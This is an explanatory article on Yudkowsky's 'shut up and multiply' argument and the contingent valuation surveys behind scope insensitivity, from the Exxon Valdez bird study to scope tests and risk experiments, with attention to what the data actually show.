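# Scope Insensitivity and "Shut Up and Multiply" as Moral Arguments in the Rationalist AI Risk Community

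## What the argument says and where it came from

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the finding that people value a good only slightly differently when its quantity changes a lot. In the best-known survey, one group offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as another offered to save 200,000. Economists and psychologists argued through the 1990s over what such answers mean, largely because governments and courts wanted to use surveys to price environmental damage. In 2007 and 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, drew a moral lesson from the same findings, which he summed up with the slogan "shut up and multiply".

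The argument is roughly that the importance of a danger grows in proportion to the number of lives at risk, but people's concern does not, so the strength of a feeling is a bad guide to where help should go. On this view, someone who wants to help should multiply the number of lives each option would save by the probability that it works, then choose the option with the largest product, even when that choice feels wrong.

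For a donor choosing between two charities, this is fairly mild advice. But the same reasoning implies that dust specks in enough people's eyes would be worse than fifty years of torture for one person, a conclusion Yudkowsky accepts. It also supports putting existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) ahead of almost every other cause. The debate continues, and in 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog sided with Yudkowsky in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

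### Yudkowsky and his readers

Yudkowsky was 27 when the first of the essays appeared in May 2007. The science journalist John Horgan introduced him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* as a self-taught theorist who never attended college. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had helped to found in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He worked there on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would be good for people. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) attempted to describe the design features such a mind would need. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, mentions a later version of the problem, which was to develop a decision theory for agents that rewrite their own source code and still keep the same preferences.

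The essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog run by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls posting on the blog every day from August 2007 through May 2009, to around a quarter of a million page views a month. He set himself a daily deadline because he suspected it would make him write faster. In 2009 the community blog LessWrong split off from Overcoming Bias, and he moved his old posts there to give it some initial content. The people who gathered around LessWrong call themselves rationalists, and many came to share his worry about AI.

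Yudkowsky wrote about birds and charity as well as AI risk. His home page presents him as working on both human rationality and AI. The clearest link between the two is an essay listed there on how cognitive biases distort people's judgement of global risks. Nobody has ever seen a human extinction, so anyone who judges the danger by how vividly it strikes them will probably get it wrong. Yudkowsky had also been wrong himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising in late 2002 what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would really have done.

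The argument also had a practical side, because the institute was a charity and money given to it could not also go to malaria nets or bird sanctuaries. A LessWrong post, *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, preserves Yudkowsky's 2011 answer to the mathematician John Baez, who had asked him to compare environmentalism with work on AI. Yudkowsky replied that in terms of expected utility (a term explained below), even a good chance of saving many more species this century could hardly compete with a tiny change in the odds of far larger outcomes. Neither of the two essays from May 2007 mentions AI, though, so it would be too simple to read the bird essay as a disguised appeal for AI research.

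### The texts in order

Yudkowsky wrote all six. The 2007 and 2008 dates also appear in the archive pages of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

- 14 May 2007, *Scope Insensitivity*: a summary of the bird survey and several like it, with the moral that an "effective altruist" has to attend to the zeroes as well as to the picture of one oil-soaked bird.
- 18 May 2007, *One Life Against the World*: saving one person may feel as good as saving everybody, but the duty to save lives does not run out after the first.
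- 19 October 2007, *Pascal's Mugging*: a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, on no evidence, to kill an unimaginably large number of people. What stops a mind that multiplies from paying?
- 30 October 2007, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*: a choice between torturing one person for 50 years and putting a speck of dust into the eyes of 3^^^3 people, a number far too long to write out. Yudkowsky at first kept his own answer back.
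- 22 January 2008, *Circular Altruism*: preferences between policies should not run in a circle, and a choice between a certain rescue and a gamble on a larger one calls for arithmetic.
- 28 January 2008, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*: a reply to Paul Gowder, a critic who had charged him with resting the whole case on intuitions he never defended.

Most of these are short posts, and the last four came out under the daily deadline. Their wording is sometimes loose, so a reader who wants exact premises has to reconstruct some of them.

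Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging*, which may be the hardest problem for his own rule, three months before *Circular Altruism*. He posed it as a problem about machines. He wrote that a person would laugh the mugger off, but an AI has no separate common sense to overrule its code, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the case into a dialogue for a philosophy journal, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, and credited Yudkowsky with the name.

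*Circular Altruism* now has two versions. An edited selection of the posts came out in 2015 as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with 333 essays in six parts. GreaterWrong's *Rationality* calls it a long introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and much of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. In the book, *Circular Altruism* became *Feeling Moral*. The new version keeps the gamble with lives and the line "Just shut up and multiply", but it drops the chain of comparisons behind the original title and replaces the dust specks and torture with a comparison between a googolplex of hiccups and one shark attack.

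The slogan has softened since 2008. The community's wiki entry, GreaterWrong's *Shut Up and Multiply*, describes a skill for cases where a calculation and an intuition disagree and a person can tell that the intuition is probably wrong. According to the entry, anyone who cannot tell should do the calculation and then go with their gut, until they have more experience. The entry's edit history on the AI Alignment Forum lists a large revision by Yudkowsky in April 2021, followed only by typo corrections.

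### Five terms

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person says they would pay for a stated benefit. Someone who would give $80 towards cleaning up a lake, but not $81, has a willingness to pay of $80. The figure depends on how much money the person has as well as on how much they care about the lake.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A traveller might give 0 to a ruined holiday, 6 to a decent one and 10 to a perfect one. The definition leaves open what the numbers measure, which could be the traveller's own pleasure, lives saved or the survival of a forest.

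The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-four chance of saving 8 people, with nobody saved otherwise, has an expected value of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0 = 2 lives. When the values come from a utility function, the sum is called the expected utility. Yudkowsky relies on an account of rational choice, stated in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, in which a rational agent takes the action with the greatest expected utility.

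*Aggregation* means combining benefits or harms to different people into one total and using that total to judge which outcome is better. If a headache counts as −1 and a migraine as −6, then ten people's headaches total −10, which is worse than one person's migraine, even though each of the ten is less badly off than the person with the migraine.

Under *linear valuation*, each additional life or harm counts exactly as much as the one before, so saving 200 people is worth 100 times as much as saving 2. Someone can aggregate without valuing lives linearly, for instance by holding that each extra life adds to the total but adds a little less than the last.

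### Three claims in one slogan

"Shut up and multiply" combines three claims that a person can accept or reject separately. Here *v*(*n*) is the value of saving *n* lives.

1. More lives saved is better: *v*(*n* + 1) is greater than *v*(*n*).
2. Value is proportional to number: *v*(*n*) = *n* × *v*(1).
3. Probabilities multiply in: a chance *p* of saving *n* lives, and otherwise none, is worth *p* × *v*(*n*).

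Together, the claims make the gamble worth *p* × *n* × *v*(1), so the slogan involves two multiplications, one by number and one by probability. An example shows how someone can accept one of the claims without accepting them all. Suppose a rescue team can save 100 people for certain, or take a 50% chance of saving 225 and otherwise save nobody. Saving more lives is better under each of the following three ways of weighing the choice.

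| How value grows with lives | Weight given to a 50% chance | 100 for certain | 50% chance of 225 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.5 | 100 | 112.5 | Gamble |
| As the square root | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | Certain rescue |
| In proportion | 0.25, out of caution | 100 | 56.25 | Certain rescue |

The square-root valuer accepts the claim about probability but rejects proportionality, while the cautious valuer counts every life equally but rejects the claim about probability. Both make the same choice, so the choice alone does not show which premise a person rejects. An argument for maximising expected utility also does not establish that lives should be counted in proportion, because the square root is a valid utility function.

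Yudkowsky does separate the claims when a critic, Gowder, presses him. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* he lists seven things Gowder might mean by "utilitarianism". Among these, he accepts that two harmful events are worse than one, that two independent occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one, and that a 50% probability of something bad should weigh half as much as the certainty of it. These correspond to the three claims above, but they are about harms, while the slogan is usually about lives.

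Linear valuation applies only to "independent" harms, which Yudkowsky explains as harms to different people that do not interact. Two deaths in a city of millions are probably independent, but the deaths of the last two people on Earth are not, because together they also end the species. Someone who accepts linear valuation can therefore think that losing the last thousand people is much worse than losing a thousand out of eight billion, as long as the difference comes from what else is lost with them.

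He also accepts an item that the slogan doesn't state, that however much worse harm A is than harm B, a small enough chance of A is better than the certainty of B. At least for someone who also accepts proportionality and the rule about probabilities, it follows that enough lesser harms can be as bad as any graver one. He rejects only one item outright, the claim that virtuous actions always correspond to maximising expected utility under some utility function.

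Critics dispute that the value of saving lives rises in proportion to the number saved, that it should be multiplied by probability, or that small harms to many people belong in the same total as a terrible harm to one. They hardly ever deny that saving two people is better than saving one.

### How much utilitarianism this takes

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. It holds that only consequences determine whether an act is right, that the consequences that matter are gains and losses of well-being, and that these add up across people.

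Yudkowsky's argument relies mostly on the adding up. A person could multiply when choosing between two vaccination programmes and still refuse to kill one patient so that a surgeon can use the organs to save five. That person would use the arithmetic within limits set by other duties, and would not be a utilitarian. The torture case requires more, because there the arithmetic has to override a conviction that many people hold as firmly as any other.

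He calls himself a utilitarian, at least when he is doing something overwhelmingly more important than his own feelings about it, which he says is most of the time. He does not think pleasure is the only good. The value of music, he writes, is more than happiness alone, and he would rather people composed it than machines without feelings, so that somebody has the joy of composing. He allows that the value of a single event may be as complicated as anyone likes, but he wants the step from one event to many, and from certainty to chance, to be simple.

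## Surveys that asked people to pay for birds, lakes and wilderness

Most of the evidence in Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* comes from environmental economics. The survival of a flock of ducks has no market price, so economists who want to put a price on it have to ask people what they would pay. In this method, called contingent valuation, they describe the benefit in a survey, explain how people would pay for it, and ask them either to name a figure or to say yes or no to a stated cost.

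The method matters most for places that few people visit. A family in Kansas might pay to keep part of the Alaskan coast clean without ever planning to go there. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls this "passive use value" and explains that people's purchases generally do not reveal it. Economists can learn something about what fishing is worth to anglers from their travel costs, but someone who is just glad that the coast is clean spends nothing.

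### The Exxon Valdez case

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year a federal appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that damages for pollution could include lost passive use value. Survey answers could now add billions of dollars to a polluter's bill, and both sides hired economists.

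*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that the State of Alaska paid for after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Interviewers spoke to 1,043 people face to face for about 40 minutes each, and asked whether they would vote for a programme of escort ships to prevent another such spill, funded by a one-off tax. The median household would pay about $30, and multiplying by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

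Exxon's economists included a group at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in North Carolina. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the group's experiments, including the bird study. The institute reissued the monograph in 2010 with two new introductions, which differ somewhat on Exxon's role in the research. Kevin Boyle, one of the team, writes that they chose their lines of research "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". William Desvousges recalls that Exxon sent its economists a list of topics it wanted studied, that the team's proposals addressed several of them, and that Exxon's people gave "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research".

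Desvousges also says that he expected the survey to pass the test and that the result surprised him. Exxon stood to gain from a survey that made the method look bad, just as Alaska stood to gain from one that made it look good. (Boyle had first agreed to work with the government's lawyers, then swapped sides with an economist whom Exxon's lawyers had hired.) But the monograph prints the questionnaires and detailed results, and the other side used them to check the work.

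### The bird study

The team wanted a topic less emotional than the spill. They had seen a newspaper article reporting that more birds died by landing in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than in the Exxon Valdez spill. Their questionnaire therefore described an imaginary federal rule that would make owners cover these ponds with wire netting.

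In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls, one in suburban Atlanta and one in a more rural area to the north, and 1,205 of them filled in a booklet, which took about 10 to 12 minutes. Each person received one of three versions at random, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The booklet explained that oil companies would pass on the cost, reminded people of their income and expenses, and asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. People could write in any figure.

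The team discarded 350 answers, or 29%. Of these, 206 contained no number. Another 95 were zeros that the team classed as protests, for instance because the respondent thought that the oil companies should pay. The team also dropped 18 answers that were too large to be credible, nearly all of them above a quarter of the respondent's income, and 31 statistical outliers. The remaining 855 answers looked like this:

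| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean payment per year | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median payment per year | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard deviation | $187 | $132 | $166 |

The standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread around the mean, are about twice the means. Because the answers vary so much, the $8 gap between the smallest and largest versions has a margin of error of roughly $29 either way. The true gap might be zero or $37.

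Desvousges and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the three distributions. They also fitted two statistical models that adjusted for respondents' characteristics. In the first, the predicted mean rose from $59 for 2,000 birds to $71 for 200,000, which was not a significant increase. In the second, it rose from $81 to $123, which was significant only at the lenient 10% level. They preferred the first model because it fitted better, but acknowledged that its differences would have been significant if the groups had been at least twice as large.

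So the study leaves open whether people ignored the number of birds or responded to it a little, but it rules out anything close to a proportional response. If payments had risen at the same rate as the number of birds, the group asked about 200,000 birds would have offered an average of $8,000 per household per year. Many households could not have paid that, and under its rules the team would have excluded an answer of $8,000 from any household earning less than $32,000.

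### Two percent of the ducks

The booklet gave the number of bird deaths and also compared it with the 8.5 million migratory waterfowl in the flyway, describing 2,000 deaths as "much less than 1 percent", 20,000 as "less than 1 percent" and 200,000 as "about 2 percent". The actual shares are about 0.02%, 0.2% and 2.4%, so the largest is a hundred times the smallest, which nobody could work out from the words alone. The team gave both numbers and percentages because people in focus groups for an earlier survey had often calculated the percentages themselves.

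This makes the result much harder to interpret. Someone who cares about each individual duck has a reason to pay more when 200,000 are dying. Someone who mainly wants ducks to survive in the Central Flyway learned from all three versions that the ponds were killing a very small part of the population, and could sensibly offer about the same amount in each case. The count and the share rose together, so the survey can't be used to distinguish these two motives. The result is good evidence that respondents weren't valuing each bird separately, but fairly weak evidence that they failed to register how much the numbers differed.

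The team's early trials suggest another explanation. Many participants were estimating what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Netting a pond costs the same however many birds would otherwise land in it, so these people would give the same amount however many birds were at risk, even if they placed more value on saving more birds. The team added a sentence in bold type asking people to focus on what the programme was worth to them, but it is hard to know how well this worked. A few early participants also worried about children falling into the ponds, so the final version said that the ponds were in remote places.

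The monograph's second experiment, on oil spills, has received far less attention. One group valued local response centres that would limit the damage from spills of under 50,000 gallons. Another valued the same centres plus regional ones for larger spills. The first group offered $144 on average and the second offered $95, apparently valuing the larger programme less. Carson (1997) objects in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the two programmes differed in more than size. Respondents read in the booklet that the local centres would prevent 90% of the damage from small spills but the regional ones would prevent only 75% of the damage from large spills, so the larger programme may have sounded less reliable.

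The same experiment also varied the form of the question. When people had to name their own figure, 3% offered $1,000 or more. When they had to answer yes or no to paying $1,000, 34% said yes. Since the format can change the answers this much, the dollar amounts in these surveys are at best a rough measure of how much people care.

### Scope elasticity

A significance test only shows whether two groups gave detectably different answers. The moral argument depends on how different they were. The usual measure is scope elasticity, the percentage change in stated payment for a one percent change in quantity. An elasticity of 1 means that payment rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 means that it does not rise at all. For a large change from quantity *Q*₁ to *Q*₂, with payments *W*₁ and *W*₂, the average elasticity is

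ln(*W*₂ / *W*₁) ÷ ln(*Q*₂ / *Q*₁).

For the birds, *W*₂ / *W*₁ is 88 / 80 = 1.1 and *Q*₂ / *Q*₁ is 100, so the elasticity is 0.095 / 4.605, or about 0.02. Someone who values lives by the square root of their number has an elasticity of 0.5, and would pay ten times as much to save a hundred times as many. The estimate is uncertain because the answers varied, but a rough 95% interval runs only from slightly below zero to about 0.1.

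Carson, who had worked on the Alaska survey, reanalysed the bird data with the highest and lowest tenth of the answers removed. Payment then rose significantly with the share of birds saved, by $8.48 for each percentage point. People would pay between $17 and $20 more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000, on a base of about $48, which is an elasticity of around 0.07. He admits that even the trimmed payments do not rise at every step, and that the study should probably count as evidence for insensitivity. His reanalysis weakens the claim that people ignored the numbers, but the elasticity is still far below 1, the value at which payment would rise in proportion to the number of birds.

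### Lakes and wilderness

In 1984, before the oil spill, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued at a government workshop that people ignore quantity in such surveys. He used a short telephone survey of people in Toronto, who were willing to pay higher taxes to protect the fish in the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of Ontario. According to Kahneman, they would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in every lake in the province. He thought they were expressing an ideological commitment rather than an economic value.

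Kahneman presented this result as a graph, without a statistical test. Carson read the values off the graph and found that people offered about 50% more for the whole province than for Muskoka. He is right that 50% is not "slightly" more, but it would be proportional only if Ontario had 1.5 times as many lakes as Muskoka. The result is therefore decent evidence that people responded weakly to the number of lakes, but poor evidence that they didn't respond at all.

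In 1992 Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published another telephone survey, with three groups of 66 to 78 people. The first group offered an average of $136 for a broad package of environmental services. The second offered $152 for better preparation for disasters, which was meant to be one part of that package. The third offered $123 for only rescue equipment and trained personnel, a part of disaster preparation. The interviewers also asked the first group how much of their $136 should go to the smaller items, and they allotted $14 to rescue equipment.

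Carson thinks most of this has little to do with scope. People in the first group had no particular reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparation. Economists also expect people to value an item less when it comes late in a list, because by then they have committed money to other things that may partly replace it. These points explain the fall from $123 to $14 reasonably well, but they are less help in explaining why the average answers for three such different things were so close. The medians did differ, however. The median for rescue equipment was $25, half the median for each of the other two.

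Exxon also sponsored a study of wilderness by the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues. Separate groups said what they would pay to protect one of three areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres in the Rocky Mountain states. Diamond's team found no significant difference, but their test ignored which area was the largest. When Carson and a colleague included the acreage, the amount offered rose significantly with size. Two other groups give a clearer comparison. One offered an average of $28.54 to protect Selway Bitterroot, the largest of the three areas, and the other offered an average of $78.90 to protect all 57 wilderness areas in the region.

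That is 176% more. Yudkowsky cites a different wilderness figure, from the economists Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard: people in four western states would pay only 28% more for all 57 areas than for a single one. The 28%, which is easy to confuse with the $28.54, makes people look far less responsive than the dollar figures do. It implies an elasticity of about 0.06 if one counts areas, whereas the dollar figures imply about 0.25, or 0.44 if one counts acres, because Selway Bitterroot alone contains around a tenth of the land.

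The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne, also funded by Exxon, repeated the bird survey but asked respondents to think aloud as they answered, with an interviewer in the room, so that they could hear people's reasoning. The three groups had only 28, 29 and 30 people. Their mean offers were $84 for 2,000 birds, $62 for 20,000 and $122 for 200,000, and the differences were not statistically significant.

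Such small groups could hardly have shown a moderate effect, and the means were heavily influenced by two of the 87 respondents, who offered $1,000 or more. Without them, the means rise steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. Carson also ran a regression on the logarithm of each payment, which reduces the influence of the largest offers, and found a significant increase. In his equation, multiplying the number of birds by a hundred roughly doubles the typical payment. He chose these analyses after the original ones had found nothing, and he used a one-sided test, so they are suggestive at best, though the medians also rise, from $25 to $30 to $50.

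The elasticities from these surveys vary a good deal:

| Survey | Increase in quantity | Payments | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls (means) | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud (means) | 100 times | $84 to $122 | 0.08 |
| Birds, thinking aloud (medians) | 100 times | $25 to $50 | 0.15 |
| Wilderness, counting areas | 57 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.25 |
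| Wilderness, counting acres | About 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 |

The famous survey has the lowest figure. All of the others are also well below 1.

### What the NOAA panel required

By 1992 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for claims after oil spills and decide whether to allow these surveys. It appointed a panel of social scientists led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In January 1993 the panel concluded that contingent valuation could produce estimates reliable enough to be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages, including lost passive use value, as long as the surveys followed strict guidelines. These called for in-person interviews, careful pretesting of the questionnaire, and a vote for or against a specific programme at a stated cost.

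Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, quote the panel's list of five faults, any one of which would make a survey's findings unreliable:

- too many people refuse to take part or to answer the valuation question;
- the answers show "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult";
- respondents do not understand the task;
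- they do not believe that the programme would fully restore the environment;
- the survey does not follow up yes and no votes, or people do not explain them by the programme's cost or value.

The second requirement attracted the most attention, which Desvousges attributes in large part to the bird study. Economists turned the requirement into the scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of the same good and the group offered more has to state a significantly higher payment. The Alaska survey could not be used for such a test because all its respondents valued the same programme.

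NOAA then paid for a survey that followed the guidelines and included a scope test. It was about chemical pollution off southern California. Interviewers told 1,857 people that two species of bird and two of fish were having trouble reproducing, and that a clean-up would let them recover in 5 years instead of 50. They told another 953 people only about the two fish, which would recover in 5 years instead of 15. The average amount people would pay, estimated conservatively, was $63.24 for the larger programme and $34.02 for the smaller one. A difference that large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

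This result clearly passes the scope test, and it comes from a much better survey than the one that had people fill in a booklet at a shopping mall. The elasticity, however, depends on how quantity is measured. If quantity is the number of species, it doubled, and the elasticity is 0.89, which is close to proportional. If it is the number of species multiplied by the years of recovery time saved, it rose from 20 to 180, and the elasticity is only 0.28. Some people may also like bald eagles more than white croaker. Most environmental programmes differ in several ways at once, which makes their sizes harder to compare than numbers of birds in an oil pond.

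### How many surveys pass

Carson collected more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and gave significantly different answers. The studies covered subjects as varied as farmland, acid rain and hospital waiting times. He concluded that insensitivity was avoidable and usually came from small samples, vague descriptions, or cheap methods such as telephone calls and mall surveys. People may also doubt that a very ambitious programme will happen. In a survey on preserving horse farms in Kentucky, respondents valued saving all the farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they doubted that the complete plan would happen.

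People respond to quantity even more reliably when each person values several amounts. Critics reply that anyone who sees the numbers side by side will try to look consistent. That may explain part of the effect, but respondents to a survey about Mono Lake in California were clearly also paying attention to what the extra water would do. They placed a high value on a first rise in the water level and a higher value on a second, but very little on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's mineral towers. In the bird study, each person saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, which made the task harder than most choices people make in shops.

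A later review of studies that had run scope tests, *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012), was less favourable. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, reports that only a little more than a third of the studies passed, while the others failed or had mixed results. Whitehead, an economist who wrote some of the studies, considers these labels superficial. He had submitted one of the studies counted as a pass with several versions of the analysis, some significant and some not. A referee called the extra versions nonsense, the editor agreed, and the published paper contained only one analysis, which passed. Another of his papers kept its different versions and was counted as mixed. He means this as a defence of the mixed studies, but it also suggests that some of the passes are less reliable than they look.

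Either count is enough to reject the strongest claim, that people state the same payment whatever the quantity. Both are consistent with the weaker claim that payments rise much less than proportionally, because a study with a large enough sample can pass a scope test with an elasticity of 0.1. Economic theory doesn't predict an elasticity of 1 either, since people have limited budgets and may value a second wilderness area less than the first. Scope tests can't settle the moral question of whether someone who wants to save lives should demand greater sensitivity to quantity.

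### The dispute over an "adequate" response

The panel had asked for adequate responsiveness, and a statistically significant difference may still be far too small to be adequate. Desvousges and colleagues argued that almost no studies provided enough information to judge adequacy. They found three that did and judged the response inadequate in all of them, including a 2009 survey on water pollution that had passed the ordinary scope test. They said neither diminishing value nor substitution between goods could explain why the difference in that survey was so small.

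Their preferred method is the adding-up test. Suppose one group values a programme with two parts, A and B. A second group values A alone, and a third values B after hearing that A is already in place. If people have consistent values, the payments for A and for B should add up to the payment for both. This is a fairer standard than proportionality because it allows B to be worth less to someone who already has A. It is also demanding, because errors in the separate estimates accumulate in the total.

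Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had carried out the water pollution survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread its scenarios. They argued that the survey belongs with the great majority of studies, to which the criteria for adequacy cannot be applied. If they are right, the review is left with only two studies, one from 1990 and Diamond's wilderness study, which is not much evidence for judging a whole method.

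Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposed asking whether the response to scope is plausible, which depends on its size as well as its statistical significance. Arrow and other members of the panel had said in 1994 that "plausible" would have been the better word. Whitehead suggested scope elasticity as a simple way to judge plausibility, but someone still has to decide which elasticities are plausible. One proposal, in a 2017 book edited by McFadden and Kenneth Train, set the minimum at 0.20. The wilderness comparison meets that minimum, but the bird study falls far short of it. Whitehead calls the cutoff questionable, and it is hard to see why 0.20 should be acceptable and 0.15 not.

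An oil company again paid for some of this research. According to Whitehead, after its Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP funded all but one chapter of the 2017 book, including an adding-up study that Desvousges, Mathews and Train had first published in 2015. Their 2012 review came out of a different damages case. Whitehead was not neutral either, having worked for the State of Florida on its claim over the BP spill.

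The 2015 study asked people what they would pay for a whole programme and, separately, for each of its four parts. The amounts for the parts did not add up to the amount for the whole. Whitehead published a critique in 2020, and the three economists answered with a list of twelve mistakes. In February 2024 he conceded one of them, an error in how he had compared two estimates, and reran the test with a different method. His new 95% interval for the value of the whole programme ran from $234 to $2,062. The four parts totalled $1,114, which is within that interval, so he concluded that the data do not show a failure to add up.

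An interval that wide would be compatible with serious inconsistency, so his result is better evidence about the quality of the survey than about whether people's values are consistent. More damagingly, he found that after weighting, the share of people willing to pay for the whole programme did not fall significantly as the cost rose. If respondents were barely reacting to the price, their answers are a poor guide to how they react to quantity.

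The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that contingent valuation remains controversial despite thousands of studies and wide use in policy. Jerry Hausman, who edited the volume of Exxon-sponsored research, still called the method "hopeless" in 2012.

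## Experiments with human lives

Someone might offer the same amount to save 2,000 ducks as 200,000 but still care how many people are saved. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Yudkowsky writes that people are insensitive to scope even when human lives are at stake, citing three papers. All three contain evidence for this, but some of it is weaker than he suggests.

### Cancer from drinking water

Chlorine kills the bacteria in tap water, but it also creates trihalomethanes, chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 to 30 years later. In the mid-1980s Carson and Robert Cameron Mitchell surveyed people in Herrin, a town of about 10,000 in southern Illinois, about whether to filter these chemicals out. Yudkowsky cites the account in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (Carson and Mitchell 1995). *Public Preferences Towards Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell 2000)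 describes the survey at length.

Such a small risk was hard to explain, so interviewers carried a chart that placed it alongside more familiar dangers and expressed each risk as a number of cigarettes smoked. A stuntman's extra risk was equivalent to smoking 33,000 cigarettes in a lifetime, and the risk of one airline flight was equivalent to smoking two. About half of the 237 respondents, chosen at random, then valued three small reductions in risk (set A), and the others valued three larger ones (set B). For each reduction, respondents stated the largest increase in their household's yearly water bill that they would vote for.

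| Set | Deaths prevented per 100,000 people per year | Offered nothing | Mean payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 87% | $3.78 |
| A | 0.43 | 66% | $11.37 |
| A | 1.33 | 42% | $23.73 |
| B | 2.43 | 58% | $15.23 |
| B | 4.43 | 39% | $26.25 |
| B | 8.93 | 20% | $44.27 |

Yudkowsky compares the payments of $3.78 and $15.23. He gives the risks as 0.004 and 2.43 deaths per 1,000, "a factor of 600", but the survey's figures are 0.04 and 2.43 per 100,000, a factor of about 61. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) already contained the same wrong numbers. A risk of 2.43 per 1,000 would have meant 24 deaths a year in Herrin, whereas the real figure works out at about one every four years.

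The scope elasticity would be about 0.22 with a factor of 600, but with the correct factor it is 1.39 / 4.11, or 0.34. Carson and Mitchell fitted curves to all six averages and got elasticities between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how they treated extreme answers and whether they allowed for each reduction's place in its set. They concluded that people do respond to the size of a risk, and the statistical tests support that conclusion.

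But these elasticities are still low, and there is more reason to expect proportionality here than with birds. Carson and Mitchell acknowledge that, under standard economic theory, payments for very small risk reductions should rise almost in proportion to the reduction, as long as the payments are small relative to income. One of their fitted curves implies that respondents valued preventing a death at about $3.5 million for the smallest reduction and only $113,000 for the largest.

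The averages also include many zeros, because more than half the respondents offered nothing for either of the reductions that Yudkowsky compares. Among those who offered something, the average was roughly $29 for the smaller reduction and $36 for the larger, so the size of the risk mostly affected whether people would pay at all. Interviewers had also told respondents that the authorities did not consider the risk high enough to worry about. The respondents drank this water themselves, so their answers are only indirect evidence about how people value strangers' lives.

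Kahneman and colleagues mention two other results. When researchers in Britain tripled the number of non-fatal road injuries that a programme would prevent, people offered to pay only 29% more, an elasticity of 0.23. In the eighth of eleven experiments in Baron and Greene's *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (1996), saving ten times as many lives had no effect on what people would pay. This experiment is the closest of Yudkowsky's examples to the bird survey.

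However, presentation can matter a great deal. Carson and Mitchell describe an experiment by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, who used three different visual aids to explain risks of death. Payments hardly changed with the size of the risk when people saw one aid, but rose almost in proportion to it when they saw another. A general inability to care about larger numbers would not explain that difference.

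### The same number of refugees in a smaller camp

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) open *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* with a remark by the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". They call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A candle's light is obvious in a dark room and barely noticeable in a bright one, and they suspected that people respond to deaths in the same way.

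In their first study, 54 students imagined that they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between programmes that cost about the same. Two would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each refugee programme with a jobs programme and a road programme at home, on a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large camp.

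Yudkowsky says the programme "garnered far higher support" when the camp was small. The difference is statistically significant, but it is about two thirds of a point on a 13-point scale, and both averages are close to indifference.

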